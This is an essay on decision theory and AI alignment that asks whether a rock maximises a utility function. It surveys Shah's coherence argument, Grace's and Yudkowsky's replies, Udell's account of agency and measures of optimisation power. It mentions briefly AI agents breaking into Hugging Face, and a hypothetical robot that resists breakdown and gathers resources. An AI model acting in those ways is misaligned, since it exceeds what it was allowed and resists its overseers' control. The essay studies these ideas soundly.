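# Does a rock have a utility function? Telling agents from other physical systems by their behaviour

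## Utility functions, choices and the case of the rock

Decision theory studies how beliefs and desires combine into choices. One of its central tools is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists build utility functions from what people buy, and writers on artificial intelligence use them to describe machines that pursue goals, but the definition also allows other physical systems to have them. Does a rock on a hillside want anything, and how could someone tell by watching only its behaviour? The rock perfectly maximises many utility functions, including one that can be written in a single line. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this shows that the idea of a utility function is empty, while others think the function correctly describes a thing with no goals.

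### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

In decision theory, an agent is whatever does the choosing. It prefers A to B if it ranks A above B, and is indifferent if it ranks them equally. A guest who takes tea when coffee is just as available prefers tea. People have long disagreed about what such a statement means. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition take a preference to be the choice itself, or a disposition to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. The difference hardly matters for the guest, but it matters for the rock, because a rock gives no sign of making judgements and an observer has only its behaviour to go on.

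An outcome is whatever the utility function is defined over. It may be a state of the world (the rock lies at the foot of the hill at noon), a whole history (the rock lay near the top for a thousand years and rolled down in a storm) or an object that someone holds (an apple). In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that covers everything the agent cares about. This definition works well for people, because we know a good deal about them in advance, but it is harder to apply to a rock, because we are still trying to find out what the rock cares about, if anything.

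A policy is a complete rule for what a system does in each situation it could meet. A thermostat's policy might be to switch the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. The rock's policy is to stay put unless something pushes it hard enough, and then to roll. Unlike a history of what a system did, a policy also covers situations that never come up, so two systems with different policies can have the same history.

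If the guest prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the utilities 2, 1 and 0 represent those preferences. So do 100, 7 and −3, because only the order matters. When outcomes are uncertain, the order is not enough. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an introduction to the subject written with artificial intelligence in mind, gives an example with fruit. Suppose an apple has a utility of 1, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. Someone offers to take your apple and flip a fair coin, giving you an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 1 for keeping the apple, so you should accept.

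The sizes of the utilities matter when choosing between gambles, because a ranking of the outcomes alone doesn't determine which gamble to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even gamble between outcomes of utility 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even gamble between outcomes of utility 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 leaves the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes it the better choice. The standard way to find the sizes is to observe how the agent chooses between gambles.

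Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The traveller's number makes sense only if she ranks lotteries by their expected utility in the first place. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed what it takes for an agent to do so. A lottery, in their sense, is any option that yields outcomes with known probabilities, and they put four conditions (axioms) on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

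- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It never lacks a ranking.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, then it ranks C at least as high as A.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent ranks B at least as high as A, it still does so after someone mixes the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion.

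Continuity implies that people would accept a small enough risk of death for ten dollars. Some say they would not at any odds, yet they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The economist Maurice Allais raised a harder problem for independence in the early 1950s. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Removing a 66% chance of $2,400 from each option in the first pair gives the second pair, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $2,400 to prefer the 34% chance of $2,400 too. No assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both choices. The axioms therefore rule out some patterns of choice, at least when the outcomes are only sums of money.

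Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences obey the four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function on the outcomes. These preferences fix the function except for its zero point and unit. The traveller's utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 could as well be 1, 4 and 5, just as one can give the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

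The theorem links a pattern in preferences to the existence of a function, but it does not imply that the agent contains or computes such a function. Economists speak of "representation" for this reason, and *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains the word as the rationalisation of behaviour by a mathematical objective. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. Robert takes every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and turns down every option that costs more than $600,000, and no options happen to fall between. His record fits a price of $510,000 per life and fits $590,000 just as well. He may have no figure in mind, perhaps because he finds it indecent to put a price on a life, and may simply rearrange the budget until he can see no way to save more lives.

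The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that the theory can be used in two directions. One can start from utilities and probabilities and work out what to prefer, or start from preferences and derive the utilities. Both are possible with a person, who can report what they want, but only the second is possible with a rock. Even for people, the derived function may not match what they really desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* records this worry about a later theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities. The same note suggests that inference to the best explanation still favours taking the derived beliefs and desires as the real ones. That seems reasonable for a person whose choices are otherwise hard to explain, but much less persuasive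 for a rock, because weight and friction completely explain its every movement.

### Going round in circles for a penny

The usual argument that anyone's preferences should obey the axioms is the money pump. This is a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one, and that leaves it where it began but poorer.

Suppose that Ann prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and that she will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one she likes better. She starts with an apple. A trader offers her a cherry for the apple and a penny, and she accepts because she prefers cherries to apples. He then offers a banana for the cherry and a penny, and she accepts again. Finally, he offers an apple for the banana and a penny, and she accepts that too. Ann has an apple again but has lost three cents. If she started with a dollar, 33 rounds of these trades would leave her with an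 apple and one cent.

No utility function over fruit can describe Ann's choices, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the banana's, the banana's higher than the cherry's, and the cherry's higher than the apple's. The apple's number would then be higher than itself. Choices are coherent when one utility function over the chosen kind of outcome accounts for all of them, and Ann's are not. She could make them coherent by dropping any one of her three preferences, so the argument gives her no reason to like apples more than cherries.

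The money-pump argument has limits, even for Gustafsson, who defends such arguments at length. In his example, a dean sells a job candidate three contracts in rotation at $20 a swap, or $60 a round. Gustafsson does not find this simple version very convincing, because a candidate who knew the whole series of offers in advance could refuse, and he constructs other versions that work against people who plan ahead. He also points out that someone who does not prefer having more money is not irrational to give it away, so the argument works only against people who mind the loss.

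A money pump also works only on something that trades. A rock never trades, so it can't be money-pumped. If immunity to money pumps were enough to make something a rational agent, a rock would be one.

### Two utility functions for a rock

Let h be any history the rock might have had, and let h* be the one it did have, in which it sat on the hillside, warmed up by day, cooled at night and slid a few centimetres in the wet spring. If we ask what the rock maximises, two utility functions fit h* perfectly.

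The constant utility function gives every history the same number:

U(h) = 0 for every h.

On this description, the rock is indifferent between all options, so anything it does maximises its utility. Total indifference also satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, since each holds when every option is ranked equally. Savage's theorem excludes it, because one of his axioms requires the agent to prefer at least one option to another. Without such a preference, one could not infer the agent's beliefs from its choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the axiom is arguably just a condition for making this inference, and not a requirement of rationality.

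The after-the-fact utility function singles out what happened:

U(h) = 1 if h = h*, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

*Consequentialists*, an online essay on what makes something an agent, constructs a utility function for a rock by going back over its history and scoring what it did at each step above every alternative. The rock then counts as striving to do exactly what it did. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues more generally that any observed history is consistent with a utility function that rates it above all others. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* applies the same idea to policies. It gives the example of a creature that merely twitches on the ground, with a utility of 1 if it does whatever it in fact does in each situation. The same kind of function could be written for a rock, whose policy is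 to stay put until pushed.

Both functions are trivial, meaning that they fit the rock's behaviour but predict nothing beyond it. The constant function ranks no history above any other, so anyone can write it down before the rock has done anything, and it will fit whether the rock rolls into the valley, splits in a frost or rises into the air. The after-the-fact function ranks the rock's actual history above all others. Its author has to copy the behaviour into it, so it predicts nothing, even though it looks highly informative because it would fit no other history. If someone wrote it from Monday's record, they could extend it to Tuesday only after watching the rock that day.

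The two utility functions also imply different preferences over lotteries. Under the constant function, the rock is indifferent between any two lotteries. Under the after-the-fact function, it prefers whichever lottery gives the higher probability to h*. The rock's behaviour cannot distinguish between these descriptions, because the rock never accepts or declines a lottery.

The rock is an extreme case of the inverse problem, which is inferring the goals, and perhaps the beliefs, behind observed behaviour. A man who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sunshine and want shade. Behaviour generally fits more than one combination of beliefs and goals, and a rock's behaviour also fits the hypothesis that it has no goals.

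There are four views on how to tell agents from other systems by their behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that every behaviour maximises some utility function, so maximising one is not evidence of having goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses his argument into three lines. *Consequentialists* accepts the same mathematics, but treats the trivial utility function as the right one for a rock and as a sign that the rock is not an agent, or is one only to a negligible degree. A third view, which draws on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that an agent is anything that people predict best by describing it as an agent. On the fourth, causal view, an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if the consequences of that behaviour changed.

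## The view that every behaviour maximises some utility function, so the notion is empty

Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every system maximises expected utility, because anyone who knows a system's entire policy can write down a utility function that the policy maximises. He was responding to an argument about artificial intelligence. Some people reasoned that a very intelligent machine would make no exploitable mistakes, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals, with terrible results if the goals were slightly wrong. Shah thought that maximising expected utility did not imply having goals, and his reason applies to rocks as much as to machines, since a utility function can be written down for either.

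### A utility function for any policy

The function scores each action as the system takes it:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The history h is everything the system has observed and done so far, and the total utility is the sum of the scores over all time steps. A system gets 1 at every step if it follows the policy, and 0 at least once if it departs from it.

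Suppose a machine can twitch (T) or stay still (S) and runs for three steps. Its policy is to twitch at the first step and then to do the opposite of its previous action. The table below gives the scores for the eight possible histories. The last column gives the totals under a corrected version of the function, explained shortly.

| History | Score at each step | Total | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|
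| TST | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| TSS | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| TTS | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| STS | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TTT | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| STT | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SST | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SSS | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The machine produces TST, which scores 3, and no other history scores more than 2, so the machine maximises U. The machine can face seven situations (one at the start, two after the first step and four after the second) and has two actions in each, so it could have any of 2⁷ = 128 policies. Each policy maximises the function built from it, so learning only that the machine maximises some function of this kind rules out none of the 128.

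A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out a flaw in it. If a system's actions can end its history early, departing from the policy may score higher than following it. Suppose the machine's motor burns out if it twitches at the first step, before it has warmed up. A machine that follows the policy twitches, scores 1 and stops for good. A machine that stays still at first scores 0, but it can then return to the policy, twitch, stay still and score 1 + 1 = 2. The function was meant to describe a machine that burns out, but a machine that protects its motor scores higher on it. Keeping the utility at 0 for every step after the first departure fixes this. Staying still at first then scores 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, compared with 1 for burning out. Shah accepted the point and explained that he had been assuming a history with no end, for which both versions work.

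The correction has a small drawback. Once the machine has departed from its policy, the corrected function scores every action 0, so it no longer favours one action over another. The policy still maximises the function in all seven situations, but the function favours a single action in only three of them: at the start, after T and after TS.

### What the axioms still require

Shah argues that this is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, even though the theorem's axioms are supposed to rule out some behaviour. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, and an observer who watches a policy play out in a predictable world never sees a choice between lotteries. Without probabilities, the axioms require only that preferences between outcomes be transitive, and the observer can always meet that requirement by ranking the history that happened above all others. Even Ann, who paid three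 cents to get her own apple back, counts as a maximiser if outcomes are whole histories, since she may have wanted exactly that series of swaps.

In a later comment, Shah suggested thinking of the theorem as a way to describe choices briefly. A full list of the choices between pairs of the machine's eight histories would have 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the eight histories is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries over those histories, so no list could cover the choices between them, but eight numbers are enough if those choices obey the axioms. The theorem allows any eight numbers. A claim that a system wants food, money or its own survival is a claim about those numbers, so it needs support from outside the theorem.

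Richard Kennaway, another commenter, called the after-the-fact utility function the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. He compared it to a theory of physics that labels whatever happens "true" and whatever doesn't "false". He also denied that it was a utility function in the theorem's sense. The theorem is about lotteries, he argued, and any real lottery would be part of a history that already had a value of 1 or 0. This objection seems weaker than the first, because one can still average the ones and zeros over hypothetical lotteries, and the resulting preferences obey the axioms. Those preferences are useless, though, because no system could face a choice between complete histories without the offer becoming part of its history.

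Kennaway had been arguing with someone who used the function as a counterexample to the claim that human behaviour fits no utility function. His opponent conceded that it was trivial, but pointed out that infinitely many utility functions fit the same behaviour and that some are simpler and more useful than others. This affects how much we can conclude from Shah's result. A strong chess program's moves maximise a function copied from the record of its games. They also come close to maximising a function that gives 1 for a win, a half for a draw and 0 for a loss. This second function lets us predict a good deal about games the program has yet to play, even though the first, which is useless for prediction, also fits its moves.

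The construction shows that a system can be described as a maximiser without pursuing any goal. This does not rule out systems that do pursue goals, and Shah never claimed that none do. He expected that a machine would usually pursue goals if it contained an explicit utility function and calculated how to maximise it, because a function that someone can write out in full has to be fairly simple.

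### The robot that only twitches

Shah's main example of a maximiser without goals is a robot that constantly twitches. Wiring a random number generator to a robot's motors would be enough to make one. He also mentions an agent that always takes the option labelled "A". Each maximises some utility function, and nobody can exploit either in any particular way. It is hard to say what exploiting the twitching robot would mean, because it doesn't seem to prefer anything.

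One commenter worried that the robot might be dangerous after all, because if it wanted to twitch as much as possible, it would have a reason to avoid breaking down and perhaps to gather resources to prevent it. Shah replied that the robot was not trying to do anything, including twitch as much as possible. If it broke down tomorrow, the utility function that fitted its behaviour would be one that gave a utility of 1 to breaking down at that exact moment. The machine with the burnt-out motor shows why the correction matters, since the uncorrected function can give higher utility to a robot that looks after itself.

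Shah argues that the robot need not be stupid. It could contain a part that predicts the future very accurately, and could know how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, without that part affecting its movements. If we refuse to call such a robot intelligent, we have made goals part of the definition of intelligence, and we can no longer infer goals from intelligence. Shah agrees that nobody would build this robot, but that is a fact about the people who build robots and doesn't follow from the axioms.

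He also considers defining a system's preferences by how it would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think. We could apply the same definition to a thermostat or a rock. If we reply that a rock can't choose, we need an account of choosing that includes an AI system and excludes the rock, and the utility function doesn't give us one.

The commenter who had corrected the construction thought an argument from size could rescue much of what Shah was criticising. A policy that reacts arbitrarily to every history needs a table with an entry for each history. The machine with two actions needs 7 entries for three steps, but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 steps, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can build such a table, so the systems that exist must have policies with shorter descriptions, and perhaps those tend to be policies with goals. Shah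 agreed with part of this, but pointed out that the twitching robot is easy to build. The rock supports his point even better, because its policy takes one line to write and it still shows no sign of a goal, so a short description is at most one of several requirements for having one.

### Grace on the pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace gave the best-developed reply in March 2021, writing for AI Impacts. She accepted that any behaviour fits some utility function. Her first objection was that this is a point about logical possibility, while people who want to predict what AI systems will do need probabilities. Coherence can make some kinds of behaviour much more likely than others without making any of them impossible.

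Her second objection was that a system's behaviour can look coherent when the system isn't. An observer can always say that the twitching creature, which she calls Alex, wanted exactly those twitches, even if Alex's real preferences and beliefs don't favour them. But if Alex can notice the conflict and correct itself, it will, and its behaviour will change.

Grace's more realistic example is a software assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, and then a $1 discount that limits you to evenings. You end up paying $6 for what looks like less than you had for $5. The assistant may like agreeing to offers, in which case nothing has gone wrong by its own standards. But if it wants you to have a better membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is giving away money for nothing and has a reason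 to change.

This argument depends on preferences being distinct from behaviour. Grace defends this distinction with an example of two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees on where to go.

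Grace then guesses where such changes lead. A creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a price of about twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting some elaborate sequence of red and blue balls, or a ride on a dolphin. It will also waste less, as a company does when it stops rotating between three chief executives with different plans. Such changes would usually make a creature better at pursuing what it already roughly wanted, and would rarely produce something like the twitching robot. Grace presents these as plausible hypotheses and does not conclude that advanced AI will have goals. People still make inconsistent choices in Allais's problem after hundreds of thousands of years, so the pressure on them to become consistent can't be very strong.

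A follow-up page by AI Impacts lists what it takes for a creature to reform itself. The creature must be able to detect the inconsistency in its preferences and to change them. The likely loss must be big enough to matter to it, and the prospect of that loss must lead it to change its preferences rather than conclude that losing money is fine when each trade seemed good. A rock meets none of these conditions, so the pressure Grace describes does not apply to it.

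The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments under the AI Impacts essay that Grace had not said what inner preferences are. Grace does suggest in a footnote that a preference is something that tends to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, but this again defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo compared expected utility to the "health points" of video game characters, who die when their points run out. He argued that one could prove theorems about health points, and doctors might find them useful for deciding whom to treat first, but nobody should design an artificial liver to have as many health points as possible.

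The example of the parked cars partly answers him, because the two cars differ inside. But we understand that difference only because the cars contain people, and we already know what it is for people to want things. If we opened an unfamiliar machine, we would need a way to tell which of its parts were preferences, and Grace does not offer one.

Shah replied in the same discussion that Grace had mistaken his target. He thought her argument worked for systems that already care about fairly simple things, but he had been attacking the idea that a system must care about something because it is intelligent. Grace then distinguished having goals weakly, with some drive towards something at least some of the time, from having them strongly, by pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. In her view, coherence pushes systems from weak goals to strong ones. Shah agreed that this made sense,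 and neither claimed to know how strong the push is. Grace added that the push probably doesn't exist for things with no goals at all. Rob Bensinger, another participant, suggested replacing "imply" with "entail" in the title of Shah's post, because "imply" can mean "make likely" in everyday speech, and the title now uses "entail".

### Yudkowsky on selection

In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers whose arguments had prompted Shah's post, replied in the comments. He thought Shah had missed how the argument works in practice. A trader can in theory money-pump anyone with circular preferences like Ann's, but Yudkowsky argued that in practice circular strategies do badly in evolution and in almost any form of reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward) that grades later outcomes. He said this is why animals mostly behave in daily life as if their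 desires had an order. A creature could in principle have a very strong preference for histories full of circular trades, but he argued that training would suppress it. His example was the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, which he thought agents that cared about arbitrary histories would have been too incoherent to do.

A commenter answered that this argument has two parts, first that the system cares about outcomes, and second that a very capable system that cares about outcomes will behave in the ways Yudkowsky fears. Shah's point was only that the second part doesn't establish the first. Training that rewards outcomes is a good reason to believe the first part, and the commenter expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But that is a prediction about how people will train AI systems, and it needs its own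 evidence.

This seems right, and it is compatible with most of Yudkowsky's case. He plausibly explains why trained machines and evolved animals rarely go round in circles. But his explanation depends on their having been trained or selected according to where they ended up, and a rock has no such history.

Another participant objected that "coherence arguments" had always included arguments like Yudkowsky's, so Shah's title was misleading. The commenter who had split the argument in two proposed a pretend stock market run by a class of unruly teenagers to show that the premise about outcomes matters. The students want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers, such as 69 and 666, and don't care about ending the lesson with lots of fake money. Anyone who did care about the money could easily profit from them, and they wouldn't mind. The other participant replied that these students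 would soon run out of money, after which coherent traders would dominate the market. That may well happen, but only because the market removes people who run out of money. The students would have lost nothing they wanted to keep, so they would have no reason to trade differently in the next lesson.

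## The view that a trivial utility function is the right answer for a rock

David Udell agrees with Shah that anyone can write down a utility function for a rock. In *Consequentialists*, he says this is the main reason people think so little of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, but he doesn't think it is a good one. We can find a simple utility function that fits a hunting cat and predicts much of what it does next, but only trivial ones fit a rock. Udell concludes that the rock isn't an agent, and he thinks the theory has given the right answer.

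### A hundred-dollar bill on a rock

The theorem allows any utility function, however complicated, which is why it applies to everything. Udell therefore gives more weight to simple utility functions, and counts something as an agent only to the extent that a simple one predicts its behaviour. By "simple" he means that the system's choices fit together when we describe them in terms of simple patterns and nearby resources, meaning things useful for a wide range of goals. A function over "amount of food eaten" meets this condition, but one over "lying exactly as this rock lay on each day of last year" doesn't.

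He then imagines putting a hundred-dollar bill on top of a rock. Almost any agent could use the money, but it brings the rock no closer to any goal. The rock has no reflexes that respond to the bill, and it doesn't resist when someone takes the bill away. It also isn't consistent about what it keeps, since a bill might lodge in a crack one day and blow away the next.

Udell allows that the rock may still value something consistently. If so, he suggests, it values "the steps in the dance of being an ordinary rock". We can make its behaviour coherent only by dividing the world into very odd outcomes. It is hard to say exactly what makes an outcome odd, but he thinks needing such outcomes is a strong hint that we are describing the wrong kind of thing. An agent that behaved just like an ordinary rock would be very strange. If it wanted to lie still, for example, it would have some reason to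 wedge itself in place or resist being kicked down the hill, and the rock does neither.

Ignoring one bill doesn't prove much, because a dog would ignore it too. But the dog would respond to a sausage, and the argument only works if the rock ignores sausages, water and everything else that agents commonly use. Choosing the right test object is a separate problem, which the AI researcher John Wentworth calls finding a measuring stick for utility. The essay *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposes a similar test, which counts an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to get things that help with almost any goal. Under this test, a machine that makes paperclips doesn't get a lower score for making few staples.

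### Bad priors and bad utility functions

Udell's preference for simple functions comes from outside the theorem, so a critic could object that he added it just to get the answer he wants. He replies that other respectable theories also need assumptions from outside. For example, Bayesian reasoning starts from a prior (the probabilities someone gives to hypotheses before seeing the evidence) and updates it on the evidence. With a bad enough prior, this never leads to the truth. Someone who starts out completely certain that a coin is fair will still think so after a thousand heads in a row. Nobody gives up probability theory for this reason, because reasonable priors are easy to find and work very well.

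His other example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter computer programs. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so a crank could design a language in which the shortest program that fits the evidence predicts that Canada will invade the United States. In a dialogue that Udell quotes, one speaker answers this worry by saying that no method can stop people from making mistakes, but a good one makes them more obvious. The crank's language would have to be enormously complicated, and everyone else would notice.

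Udell thinks the rock's utility function is like the crank's language. The rules allow it, but it is complicated and ugly, and someone has visibly built the answer into it. The comparison answers the complaint that any theory with a free choice in it is worthless, but it doesn't show how to make that choice. This matters especially for rocks because their behaviour is so easy to describe.

### Agents as sets of reflexes

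Udell's account of what agents are starts from a definition of a living thing as a pocket of order that stays stable in a disorderly world. A bird, for example, turns seeds into more of its own body and gets rid of disorder as heat and waste. Udell replaces order with resources in general. On his account, an agent has a place to store resources and a set of reflexes that together bring them in.

The reflexes have to work together. If animals had random reflexes, one might eat a blue fruit on seeing it, while others might hide it, run away from it or jump on it. Most combinations of reflexes would achieve nothing. An animal that puts everything it finds into its mouth and spits out whatever is there will starve, even though each reflex works perfectly. A hunting animal uses energy in the chase to get more from the prey, so it does best if a calorie carries the same weight in all its reflexes.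 Udell compares a cat that stalks mice with a cat having a seizure, which can't even walk in a straight line because different parts of its brain fire independently. When we see a cat catch a mouse, we can infer that the parts of its brain are working together.

In an earlier post, *Agency and Coherence*, Udell describes how selection could produce such reflexes. He imagines simple creatures that copy themselves and respond to each situation by turning it into another one. Some end up back where they started. Others get somewhere, but by a less reliable route than they could have taken. A few never double back, and selection favours those that end up in situations that help them reproduce.

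The strength of this selection depends on what a creature gives up to be coherent. A commenter compared a creature that never makes a mistake and takes 1 unit of time per step with one that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but takes only 0.99 units per step. The faster creature has a 0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 50.5% chance of completing 68 steps without a mistake, so it wins most races of up to that length. At 69 steps, that chance falls just below half. Coherence is therefore an advantage mainly in long tasks, where small mistakes add up, unless other creatures can exploit the mistakes.

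Udell thinks the main benefit of coherence is efficiency in ordinary life, and that protection from traders like the one who took Ann's pennies matters less. For example, a predator that wastes fewer movements can run for longer. Udell's account avoids an awkward result of the money-pump argument, that a rock passes the test because it never trades. On this account, being impossible to exploit does not count in a rock's favour, because the rock has no reflexes that bring anything in. A hollow in its surface may hold rainwater for weeks, but the rock does nothing to fill the hollow or keep the water there.

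One reader complained that this account picks out agents by what they accumulate and doesn't explain what sort of thinking makes them accumulate it. That is true, but it is less of a problem for an observer who can see only behaviour. The account may also include too much. Another reader, who liked the theory, compared agents to fires, which use a little heat to produce more by consuming fuel. A fire responds to nearby fuel, so anyone who wants to exclude it will have to explain why heat doesn't count as a resource or why a fire doesn't store it.

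### Optimisation power

We can put Udell's claim about rocks into numbers using a measure that Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We take the outcome that a system reached, count how many of the possible outcomes are at least as good by the system's own preferences, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The optimisation power in bits is

−log₂ (share of outcomes that are at least as good).

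*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later discussion, gives the example of getting the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or 1/4, are at least that good, so the optimisation power is 2 bits. A system that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits.

Suppose we watch an object for ten steps and note at each step whether it moves. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records. Under the constant utility function, all records are equally good, so the share is 1 and the score is 0 bits. Under the after-the-fact function, only the actual record is good enough, so the share is 1/1,024 and the score is 10 bits.

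To judge whether 10 bits of optimisation are evidence of an agent, we have to subtract the number of bits needed to describe the goal. An arbitrary record of ten steps usually takes about 10 bits to describe, one for each step. Only 255 descriptions are shorter than eight bits, so at most about a quarter of the 1,024 possible records could have one. *Goals and short descriptions* makes the same point about policies, most of which we can't describe more briefly than by listing what they do in each situation. Subtracting the 10 bits of description from the 10 bits of optimisation leaves nothing.

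Yudkowsky raises this problem himself. If 30 coin flips give a random-looking string of heads and tails, how do we know that some mind didn't want exactly that string? He answers that we use up some of our evidence in working out that there is a mind, what it wants and how powerful it is. The hypothesis of a mind is worth having only if it then lets us predict more than we used up, which he calls making an "epistemic profit".

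A rat's utility function can account for more bits than it takes to write down. Suppose a maze has ten junctions, each with a left and a right turn, and food at one of its 1,024 ends. If the rat finds the food, it has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. If "goes to the food" takes 30 bits to write down, that is 20 bits more than it accounts for after one maze. But if we move the food around and the rat finds it in all twenty mazes, the same 30 bits account for 200. Someone who writes a new function after the fact for every maze uses 10 bits to account for 10 each time, so there is never a net gain.

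A null result about a rock can be informative when we compare it with the result for a rat. The constant function scores 0 bits for both, so that score alone doesn't distinguish them. We can tell them apart if we try other utility functions and find one that scores far above 0 bits for the rat but none that does for the rock.

The score can be misleading as evidence of an optimiser. A commenter pointed out that it counts all outcomes at least as good as the actual one, whereas the evidence depends on how likely the actual outcome was with and without an optimiser. If we knew that any optimiser would exert at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits would be evidence that there was no optimiser, even though a result at least that good would happen by chance only once in 1,024 times.

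### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has turned this kind of accounting into a definition. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs such that

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + B + g

for every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by U and those beliefs. B is the cost of the beliefs, which grows as they move away from a standard prior that favours simple hypotheses. So a policy scores highly if it pursues a goal that is short to describe, and if no short policy would achieve that goal equally well.

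The definition includes B because strange beliefs can explain behaviour just as easily as strange goals. The rock could want to go to the sea but believe that the slightest movement would destroy the world. This explanation fits everything the rock does, but Kosoy's measure penalises the complexity of the belief as well as that of the goal.

Both trivial functions now score about 0. Under the constant function, every policy does equally well, including the shortest ones, so g cannot be high. Under the after-the-fact function, π does at least as well as itself, so K(π) ≥ K(U) + B + g. But U contains a copy of π, which makes K(U) about as large as K(π), so g can be no more than about 0.

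A commenter raised a similar point with Kosoy as an objection. An after-the-fact utility function takes hardly longer to write down than the policy it copies, so the commenter asked whether every policy could pass as goal-directed with almost no added description. Kosoy replied that this was exactly why the measure rules out such functions, since a policy scores high only if its description is much longer than the goal's.

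If the measure counted only program length, even a perfect chess player would score very low. A short program can play perfectly by searching every possible continuation and choosing the best, though it would take far too long to run. Kosoy's original version of the measure therefore also counts the time and memory that a program needs, both when it runs and when someone prepares it. It counts the logarithm of the time, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much as storing n bits. Checking who has won a chess game is quick, while finding winning moves takes either a long search or a lot of stored knowledge, and a good player's score comes from that difference.

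The definition also implies that a rock's score, g, must be very low whatever utility function we assign to it. K(U) and B can't be negative, so g can never be larger than K(π), the length of the policy, and a rock's policy is very short.

### Staying still ten times

The rock's short policy is a problem for the simpler accounting. An arbitrary record of ten steps takes about 10 bits to describe, but "stay still every time" takes far fewer. Suppose it takes 3 bits. The after-the-fact function then takes 3 bits to describe and scores 10, for a net score of 7. If the rock stays still for a thousand steps, it scores 1,000 bits, and the description of its goal is hardly any longer. By this count, a rock could easily score higher than the rat.

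The mistake was to treat all 1,024 records as equally likely, which compared the rock with an object that has an even chance of moving at every step. Few objects behave like that. We could instead compare the rock with a mixture of policies that favours simple ones, giving a policy with an n-bit description a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. Staying still then has a probability of 2⁻³ = 1/8, so it scores only 3 bits and the gain disappears. The table gives approximate figures in bits.

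| Utility function | Cost to describe | Score against random records | Profit | Score against simple policies | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After-the-fact, arbitrary record | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After-the-fact, "stay still every time" | 3 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

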